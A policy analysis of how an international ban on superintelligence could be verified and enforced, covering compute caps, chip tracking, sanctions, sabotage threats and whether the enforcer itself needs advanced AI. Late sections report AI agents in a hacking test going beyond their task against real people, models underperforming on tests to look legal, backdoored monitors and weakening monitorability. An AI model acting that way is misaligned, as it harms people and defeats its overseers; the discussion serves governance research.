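To keep the original five years, governments would have to shrink the largest uninspected group just as fast. The limit would reach a single chip after two and a half years of threefold improvement, or about 19 months of sixfold improvement. After that, inspectors would have to check ordinary offices and homes. Developers who obeyed the cap would benefit from the same improvements, so the best legal model would also get more capable every year.

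These figures apply if progress continues at its past rate. An agreement would presumably slow progress by closing the largest laboratories, but progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Inspectors would have almost no time to adjust to a jump like that.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a fixed amount of computing out of reach forever. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If defenders needed longer, governments could limit chip production and perhaps large algorithmic experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects relying mainly on defences, because it predicts that superintelligence will create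 at least one danger that nobody can defend against. It therefore proposes restricting research on better algorithms too, so that the cap on computing stays effective for longer. A few years of reliable inspection might be enough if Baker and colleagues are right about defences. Otherwise, the agreement has to control algorithmic research as well as chips.

### Ways around a cap on training

Developers might also split a training run between many locations. This is harder than using one large data centre because the sites have to exchange data over slower connections, but the methods are improving. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, even though no single site would look large enough. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on finding buildings. Whistleblowers and spies would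 remain useful, since a project with many sites probably needs more people. In the extreme case, if thousands of home computers could train a dangerous model together, a register of specialised chips would not reveal the project at all.

A cap on training also does not cover the use of a finished model. Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models in 2024, developers have got better answers by running a model for longer on each problem. This is called inference and does not count as training. Slow cables would not prevent much of it either, because they are meant to allow inference. Inspectors would have to find every copy of a model and learn what it was being used for, which is far more intrusive than counting operations.

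Models that companies have already published add to this problem. The draft agreement sets a stricter limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models, but 16 uninspected chips could reach that in about six months, even without better algorithms. The longer governments wait to agree on a cap, the more capable the published models will be.

### Could inspectors check research?

Much of the research that makes training more efficient needs very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

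An idea for improving AI that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at large scale. Researchers would therefore need more chips to find out which ideas were worth using, which would make them easier to catch. An agreement could make ideas hard to test, even though it might not be able to stop people having them.

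Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research. Some would apply to companies known to have the necessary skills. Inspectors could work there full time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and software could search the companies' code for forbidden methods. Others are meant to find secret projects through search warrants, informants and sting operations. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, but no state has ever used that right.

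The number of people to monitor is manageable for now. Scher estimates that tens of thousands at most have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher also guesses that a ban would cut effort on this research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. That guess depends on governments enforcing the ban, and it applies better to companies and universities than to a secret government project, whose staff would have official protection.

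Watching researchers would also take away some of their privacy and freedom, and it will become less useful as research is automated. An AI system that does research can be copied easily and has no colleagues who might report it. But if inspectors know where it is running, they can record everything it does, which would be much harder to justify with a person.

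## Who could punish a breach if there is no world government?

Inspectors who find a secret training run achieve little unless someone stops it or punishes the violator. A world government could do this, but at least four other arrangements would leave enforcement to existing states.

| Enforcer | Who decides? | What is the penalty? | Whom can't it reach? | What would make it credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
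| **Great-power coalition** | The United States and China, by consensus | Sanctions, loss of chips, and finally force | Either of the two leaders, if it blocks a decision | Chips in known places, where others can disable them |
| **Denial of chips and markets** | Governments of the supplying and buying countries | No new chips, fewer customers | A state with a stockpile or its own factories | Reliable supplies for states that comply |
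| **National safety institutes** | The institutes of member states | An order to pause | Secret state projects, and governments that overrule their institute | Checks by foreign institutes, backed by trade |
| **Threatened sabotage** | Each state for itself | Loss of the project | Hidden or well-defended projects | Good intelligence and a proven ability to do damage |

### A coalition led by the United States and China

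*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also sets out who would enforce its limits. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Under the council, a technical body would keep a register of chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

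Much of the enforcement would happen before anybody broke a rule. Governments would have 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of chips into declared sites. Developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs above 10^22 operations. Either country could stop a project in the other by refusing to sign, without proving wrongdoing. Each government would worry that the other might use this power to hold back a commercial rival.

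If one government suspected another of cheating, it would ask for an explanation. The other would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions.

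Under the draft, members are to try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first, except in an emergency. The last resort is "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that took such action would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop.

This arrangement could probably restrain most third countries, which depend on the two leaders for trade and often for chips. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Third countries would need to be restrained too, because if the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else, the paper estimates that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

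The coalition is much weaker against the two countries that lead it. Because the council decides by consensus, China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting each run its own verification. Any member may also take Protective Actions without the council's permission, though the council reviews them afterwards. So if one leader cheats, the coalition relies on the other to punish it.

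### Denying chips and markets

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a gentler penalty for use in climate policy. Countries would form a club whose members all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same small tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, only coalitions that did very little were stable without the tariff, because each region preferred to let others pay for cutting emissions. With the tariff, a large club could be stable, but keeping members became harder as the carbon price rose, particularly above about $50 a ton.

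Access to AI chips is valuable, and so few companies can make them that a handful of governments could cut off a violator without asking the UN. The MIRI draft already works partly as a club, since its technical body would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse them to outsiders. Members could also stop outsiders from renting chips. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consent even between members. A country cut off from new chips would find its existing ones out of date within a few years, but a country that had built its own factories could leave the agreement and keep producing chips.

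Denying a violator new chips works slowly, however, because the chips it already has could be enough for several large training runs. It would also work worst against the two most important countries, because the United States designs most of the chips and China is building up its own industry.

A second weakness is that chip bans cost the countries that impose them. Nordhaus's tariff is a credible threat because a small tariff tends to benefit the country that collects it, whereas a supplier that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Even so, in the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale became public only in 1987.

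Governments also can't threaten to withhold something they have already withheld. The United States keeps its best chips from China to preserve its lead, whether or not China shows restraint. For denial to work as a penalty, the United States would have to supply chips while China kept an agreement and stop if China broke it. This would mean giving up some of its present advantage. Many American officials would probably refuse, especially if they expected China to stockpile the chips and then cheat.

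### National institutes that can order a pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review from March 2025, proposes a treaty that would allow training runs above a compute threshold only if developers pass audits of their models, security and risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The pause is the main penalty, and it could be expensive for a company whose data centre sits idle.

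The existing proposals covered in the review set thresholds for regulation from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some would allow only a joint international laboratory to build larger models. Tolga Bilge's proposal, for example, would reserve training above 10^23 operations for such a laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25.

An order to pause needs evidence, and the institutes' tests are not yet good enough to settle an argument between rivals. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score considerably. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. According to Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it might answer hard questions about biology and still be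 unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. An institute could then refuse permission without proving that a model is dangerous. But if nobody can reliably prove safety, the institute could never justify giving permission, and the conditional treaty would become a ban.

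The institutes belong to governments, which can overrule them. An American institute would find it hard to pause a leading American company because foreign colleagues were worried, and it might not know about a secret military project. The international network that nine countries and the European Commission launched in November 2024 did not include China. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed giving such a system more force by having an international body certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import AI-based products from uncertified countries or to sell them the necessary hardware. The proposal resembles Nordhaus's club and has similar trouble with countries that are too important to the others to exclude.

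### The threat of sabotage

States could also deter each other without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would damage the project, starting with covert interference in a training run and going as far as an attack on the data centre. The expectation of this response should deter every state from trying.

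MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. Nuclear deterrence depends on a state being able to strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, a state strikes before its rival finishes its AI project, so it has to detect the danger in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable deterrence regime.

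Critics doubt that a state would know when to strike. Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could move towards full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The plan is also circular, because rivals are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, but they can't make a precise threat until they can see what they are threatening. Jason Ross Arnold likewise argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably.

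Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to notice it. They also think deterrence can work with a vague trigger. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because a national blackout is obvious, whereas foreign spies would have to work out how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems were doing.

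It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. Developers can usually restart training from a saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

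Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that joint restraint is worth 3 to a state and winning alone is worth 50, while a sabotaged project leaves it with 1. The state does better to race unless sabotage works at least 96% of the time. If its rivals also imposed other penalties, so that a failed attempt was worth −10, sabotage would have to work only about 78% of the time to deter it. But those penalties might mean attacking targets unrelated to AI, which is more likely to start a war.

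Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it doesn't stop a project. The builder has to spend money on protection instead of research, and a state that refuses all talks while fortifying its data centres reveals its intentions. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for risks that come from any race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* partly agrees, finding that both deterrence and a race raise the risk of escalation. It expects deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous projects harder to find.

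The threat also works only if laboratories are secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but open enough for foreign governments to watch and damage their work, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, since the threat works whoever carries it out. But a government that can't tell why its training run failed might blame a rival for an accident and retaliate.

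Sabotage looks more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. MIRI recommends setting the triggers much earlier, for example when a state makes advanced chips or gathers too many in one place. Inspectors can see both more easily than they can judge how far AI has taken over research. The MIRI draft would also concentrate chips in declared sites, so other states would know what to disable.

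### Would it be legal to use force?

The UN Charter generally forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: consent from the affected state, authorisation from the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. They conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent attack on the United States. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would therefore be illegal without another justification.

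The legal rules are more permissive about covert interference. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as force, and they know of no rule that forbids all cyber sabotage. Corrupting the data could still break the separate rule against coercing another state in its own affairs. But they based their post on a 2024 book chapter about ordinary competition between the United States and China, and did not consider a project that might kill everyone.

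The MIRI draft argues that superintelligence could develop so quickly that self-defence would require pre-emptive action. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Neither claim describes settled law. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it said it was defending itself against a future nuclear bomb, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Governments said much less when Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007. States may therefore have become more tolerant of such strikes, but few have openly accepted a right to carry them out.

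Consent may be a better legal basis. Under the MIRI draft, members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate Protective Action as aggression. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can validly consent to force years ahead, and a country that never joined would not have consented. States can also abuse such clauses. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to take action to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, and Turkish troops are still there. The draft prohibits permanent occupation and regime change, but a strong state could ignore those limits.

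Some lawyers would rather act much earlier. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that international law should address the risks of developing disruptive military technology, not only its use in war. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent legal work on regulating AI in response to AI companies' warnings.

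The law may not restrain a powerful state that has decided to attack. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the American strikes on Iran in 2026 are part of a pattern of the United States treating the ban on force as optional. The legality of a strike on a data centre would still influence whether the attacker's allies helped and whether the target's friends retaliated.

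### When a great power breaks the agreement

All four methods work best against weaker countries. If the United States or China broke the agreement, it could veto any Security Council sanctions or use of force in response. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

Other states can still act outside the UN Security Council. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed a Council resolution condemning the invasion. The General Assembly then condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but its resolution was not binding. The United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and restricted its imports of technology. So a coalition can impose heavy economic losses on a permanent member of the Council without a world government. But Russia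 was still fighting three years later, partly because China and India kept buying its oil. Sanctions that work this slowly would be of little use against a training run that takes a few months.

The United States and China can hurt each other quickly. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Before the end of the month the two governments had agreed to a truce, and China suspended the new controls for a year. Neither needed a higher authority to make its threat believable. However, both were bargaining over trade and chips, and a government that uses its best threats on trade may have fewer left for enforcing an AI agreement.

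Force is hardest to threaten against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft mentions alternatives that don't require an attack. American and Chinese officials could put switches in each other's data centres that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their licence. A licence is harder to evade than a switch, because a violator might block the shutdown signal, whereas an unlicensed chip would stop by itself. Countries could also keep important data centres in a third state, which would seize them if the owner left the agreement.

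If these devices worked, a weaker state could disable a stronger state's chips, so, contrary to premise 4, an enforcer would not have to be stronger than every violator. But the devices would have to withstand attacks by the state that holds the chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could. Governments would also have to accept that a rival could switch off systems on which their hospitals, banks and perhaps armed forces depended. A false alarm or a hacker could also trigger a shutdown. Governments would accept the switches more readily in data centres used only for training new models, where a mistaken shutdown would mainly waste time and money.

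The draft's rule on leaving shows the same difficulty. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it left. This is much stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice. A small country might have to comply, but a great power that had decided to leave could keep its chips.

### Leaders who disagree about the danger

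Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think great powers would have little reason to cheat. Like Katja Grace, they argue on the book's website, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, that superintelligence would kill its builder too. Leaders who understood this would join a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives. They point out that North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because it does not want to be destroyed.

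Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a leader who saw the odds differently might go ahead. They imagine one who expects a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This leader would gain on average unless the disaster were more than 19 times as bad as success was good, or more than nine times as bad if the chance of disaster were 10%. The MIRI draft gives about 10% as the estimate of many experts, which is much closer to this leader's 5% than to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster. Governments that accepted the experts' figure could therefore still disagree about whether to take the risk.

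Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all feared superintelligence and said they would act in self-defence, even a leader elsewhere who doubted the danger would probably not dare to build it. If that failed, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, or even war. This could work against a smaller state, but it doesn't cover what would happen if the doubter led one of the great powers on their list.

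They cite the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for this kind of enforcement. Eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The war had several causes, but the strike had not settled the dispute.

Wagman proposes a way for governments to cooperate without trusting each other or agreeing on much. Washington and Beijing will not soon agree about privacy, censorship or military AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. They would agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear, rather than negotiate how fast AI should move. The signs could include AI systems doing much more research on their own, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, or a sudden rise in a developer's use of chips. Wagman accepts that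 perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the pact is the rational choice.

A sceptical leader could accept a pact like this more easily than a ban, because someone who thinks the danger is remote can agree to stop at a warning sign they never expect to see. The pact becomes harder to keep once a sign appears, because the leading country then has to stop just as its lead is becoming most valuable. It might dispute the evidence, and MIRI thinks states would struggle to observe one trigger, the growth of automated research.

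Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere warier of dealing with them. Many governments have changed their laws to get off these lists, which is a form of enforcement without a world government. But the FATF decides by consensus, and both the United States and China are members. In 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership because of the war in Ukraine but did not blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's requests.

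## Would the enforcing body itself need advanced AI?

Wagman's pact would work only if the governments behind it could keep up with the AI they were trying to limit. Premise 5 is that they would need advanced AI of their own to do so. It combines three claims: an enforcer needs such AI to watch enough activity, to understand the systems it regulates, and to defeat a violator whose AI is stronger than the law allows. Each could be true without the others, and one that is false today could become true in a few years.

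### Where the idea comes from

A singleton, which Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, does not have to use AI. It has the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could have these powers. Even a shared moral code might be enough. If people who followed the code favoured one another and could tell who else followed it, everybody else would gain by adopting it.

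Bostrom lists AI, better surveillance and reliable lie detection among the technologies that could help a singleton form. He also expects that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. This is weaker than premise 5 because it treats advanced AI as one possible way among others to get a world enforcer.

Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) comes much closer to premise 5. He argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that humans will become less able to monitor it. He thinks government agencies are already too slow. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and would avoid actions that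 a strong majority of people would oppose. It would also resist changing its own goals or quickly raising its own intelligence, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, calls the Nanny's intelligence "mildly superhuman". (The Singularity is a predicted point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow.) But the 2011 essay compares the gap between the Nanny and people to the gap between people and apes, which is a larger difference than "mildly" suggests. Most proposed bans on superintelligence would presumably forbid such a system.

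Critics asked Goertzel how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself. He compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That answer is fair if people are still building the technology, because the Nanny could stop them early. It does not help if a smarter AI already exists, and the Nanny's reluctance to improve itself would make it easier for a rival to overtake it.

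Turchin and colleagues think a much less capable enforcer might be enough. The second of their four levels, for example, would rely on an enormous store of data and recorded solutions. They expect it to be fairly safe, partly because it would be too big to escape over the internet. Their police force of narrow AIs would work like an immune system, in which many systems would together be more capable than any single rogue AI. They also report Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making Goertzel's Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making self-improving AI safe. Turchin and colleagues hope for an enforcer strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control.

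According to Premise 5, a world enforcer needs advanced AI, but Turchin and colleagues think that building an AI Nanny may itself require a world government. Goertzel largely agrees. He thinks that either one party would have to install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do now. But governments do not have to create the enforcer and the advanced AI at the same time. A few of them could begin with human inspectors and ordinary software, and add better tools as they came to trust each other.

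### Is it really a contradiction?

The enforcement paradox is a contradiction only if the ban also covers the enforcer and enforcement requires AI more advanced than the ban allows. Many laws exempt the people who enforce them. In most countries, for example, police may carry weapons that ordinary citizens may not.

Whether an exemption makes sense for AI depends on the reason for the ban. If governments mainly fear misuse of superintelligence, they could in principle allow one trusted body to have it, although that body might abuse its power. If they fear that nobody can control superintelligence, the enforcer's system would be as dangerous as a violator's. The paradox is therefore most serious for people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect any superintelligence to kill its builder and so cannot accept an enforcer that owns one. If researchers learned to build a safe one, much of the reason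 for the ban would disappear, but somebody would still have to stop careless developers from ignoring the safe methods.

The IAEA inspects nuclear programs without having nuclear weapons of its own. When it checked in 1993 that South Africa had dismantled its weapons, it borrowed experts from countries that still had them. This counts against the claims that an enforcing body would need advanced AI to watch for violations and understand what it finds. It is weaker evidence on whether the body would need advanced AI to defeat a violator, because the states that act on the IAEA's findings include some with nuclear weapons.

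### Watching for breaches

How much AI an enforcer needs for surveillance depends on what it has to look for. People can count chips in a few thousand data centres using cameras, power meters and simple software. The program Clymer tested for spotting data centres in satellite images is a narrow AI tool, and few people would propose banning it.

A rough calculation suggests that human inspectors could keep up with monitoring chips but not AI research. Suppose software checks each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips once a day and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks. That would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day, which about 200 inspectors could handle if each resolved ten a day. Now suppose the software instead checks a billion research tasks a day for violations of a limit on AI research. Judging research is much harder than checking where a chip is, so one false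 alarm in every 100 checks might be a good result. That would mean ten million false alarms a day, which would take a million inspectors to resolve.

An enforcer in that position would need AI that could do most of the sorting, which would require it to understand research fairly well. Enforcing limits on chips does not require such AI yet. But as better algorithms make it possible to break a limit with fewer chips, inspectors would have to check more places and look at what people do there. Goertzel's claim that humans will fall behind would then become more convincing.

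Turchin and colleagues suggest building the surveillance from many separate AI services, an idea they take from the engineer Eric Drexler. Each service would do one job and have no goals of its own. They also mention the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that such tools tend to become agents, because a system that can act alone is more useful. An enforcer would have a strong reason to allow this. If a monitor has to wait for an official to read its report, a violator gains hours or days, whereas a monitor with authority to shut down chips could act in seconds. Governments could therefore start with a simple alarm and end up with something closer to Goertzel's Nanny.

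### Understanding the systems

An enforcer does not need to understand a model to know how many operations went into training it. The September Call for Control and several bills in Congress propose rules about what a model can do, which take much more expertise to enforce. The enforcer's staff must know how to test frontier models, and developers must give them access.

Public institutes already do some of this without building frontier models. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests leading systems before and after release, and developers work with it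 to improve their safeguards. Experts from the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies help it follow new threats.

Institutes can also share what they learn. In May and June 2026, AISI announced an agreement to exchange research findings with its Australian counterpart, a joint statement with Germany, and the release of some of its evaluation software. A country that joined an international agreement would therefore not have to develop every test from scratch.

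Access to models is harder to share than software. AISI relies largely on companies' cooperation, and a company that expected a bad result could cooperate less. The EU is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators does not bind Anthropic's competitors. A worldwide enforcer would need a legal right of access in the United States and China.

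Testing can also be dangerous. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. So an enforcer may have to run dangerous AI even if it never builds any, and it needs the security to do so.

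People cannot read everything an AI agent does during a long task, so testers increasingly use AI to help. One frontier agent now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. This is probably the best evidence that an enforcer would need AI about as capable as the systems it regulates.

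The enforcing body might not need more capable AI. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed monitoring a superintelligence through a chain of systems, in which people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, that AI checks a slightly better one, and so on. A mistake anywhere in the chain could make it fail. But if a ban on superintelligence is working, there is none to check, so the chain can be very short. Inspectors who found an illegal model could delete it without understanding it. A model just over the legal limit would be harder to catch if it performed worse in tests than it could, because it would look legal.

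### Defeating a stronger AI

An enforcer that acts early does not need a stronger AI than the violator's. A half-trained model cannot defend its data centre, and anyone who controls the electricity or the supply of chips can stop the training. Chip controls therefore avoid the paradox if they work before the model is finished.

Suppose they fail. An agreement caps training at 10^24 operations, and a hidden project with 10,000 chips ignores the cap. At the speed assumed earlier, the project would take about nine and a half months to train a model with 10^26 operations, a hundred times the cap. The enforcer would have only legal models to use against it. But the enforcer and its allies could have most of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or about 2,000 for each one in the hidden project, so they could run far more copies of their models.

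Nobody knows how far having more AI models can make up for having weaker ones. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in a chess game against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. They played well, but Kasparov won. Numbers help more in searching software for weaknesses, because each copy of a model can examine a different program. So an enforcer with weaker AI might be able to repair its networks before an attack, but it would be in more trouble if the violator's model designed a weapon that none of the enforcer's models could anticipate. The violator's model would not have to be superintelligent. Turchin and colleagues note that even an AI that never improved itself could give its owner a decisive advantage by designing weapons or planning a war.

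Better algorithms make the enforcer's position harder over time. If the agreement keeps the cap at 10^24 operations, legal models and the enforcer's tools both improve every year, but the legal models may eventually become as dangerous as the ones the ban was meant to prevent. If governments keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady, the enforcer's tools stop improving, while a secret project can carry on. If such a project tripled what it got from each chip every year, the enforcer's 2,000-to-one advantage would be gone in about seven years, or in a little over four if the improvement were sixfold. These figures are pessimistic because a small secret team would probably not match the pace of the whole field. They are also too optimistic in assuming that many weak models can equal one strong one.

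The worst case for the enforcer is a government or company that trained a very capable model before the agreement began and kept it secret. Limits on new chips would come too late, since running the model takes far less hardware than training it. Other states could deter a government that owned such a model by threatening sanctions or, in the extreme, nuclear retaliation. These threats wouldn't work against a model that had escaped its owner's control, because it would have no cities or economy to threaten. In that case the enforcer might well need AI of similar strength, and premise 5 would be right.

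Preparing for this case could cause a different disaster. Turchin and colleagues warn that building an AI to stop everyone else's would be extremely provocative. If an American system acted against Chinese developers, that might count as an act of war under international law. A rival that learned of the plan might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

### An exemption for a few

Governments could write an exemption into the agreement, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for five nuclear powers. They might grant it to a joint international laboratory like the one Bilge proposes. Turchin and colleagues compare a shared AI project of this kind to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to the Baruch Plan. The laboratory could develop strong monitoring systems and reserve them for use against violators.

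A shared laboratory would fit a ban aimed at misuse better than one aimed at loss of control, because its staff could make a fatal mistake as easily as anyone else, although they would not be racing a known competitor. They would also have no obvious point at which to stop. If their system had to stay ahead of a hidden rival whose strength they could only guess, every rumour of a secret project would be a reason to make it more powerful, and the exemption could recreate the race inside a single organisation.

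The nuclear precedent also suggests that exemptions are hard to take back. The five recognised nuclear powers have all promised to pursue disarmament, but they still have nuclear weapons. Countries without a share in an AI laboratory could reasonably expect an AI exemption to last too, and might refuse to sign. If individual states held the exemption, the members would also need a way to stop those states, which would have the strongest AI, from breaking the agreement.

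### Who would trust the monitor?

If an American company supplied the AI that checks data centres for breaches, Chinese officials would want to know whether it treats American breaches like Chinese ones. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on protecting AI from tampering, distinguishes several ways to corrupt a model. Outright sabotage makes the model worse at its job, so ordinary performance tests can reveal it fairly easily. Subtler methods include training the model to favour one political side, giving it a secret loyalty to someone whose interests it then serves, and adding a backdoor that a particular phrase or image activates. The paper's example is a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or refuses to attack.

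A monitor with a backdoor could likewise ignore any training run whose files contained a chosen phrase. Random tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor. If the phrase is five words long, each from a list of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible phrases, and trying them all at a billion a day would take more than 270 million years. Random checks work well for catching a developer who has falsified one record in a thousand, but they are nearly useless against somebody who can choose a single exception in advance.

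*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different way to use AI in an agreement, without a central monitor to judge every action. A state's own AI agents would follow its instructions unless they would break a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult an arbitration body's rulings. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance was too high.

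The proposal partly responds to a problem that AI agents would create for treaties. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law, which the paper calls a "henchman", might break a treaty whenever that seemed useful, even without an order. Other governments could not easily tell this from a deliberate breach, so a state that meant to comply would have trouble proving it. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell journalists about them, and henchmen would be less likely to do either. If agents that refuse illegal orders did most AI research, they might decline to help with a forbidden training run, and foreign inspectors would have less to check.

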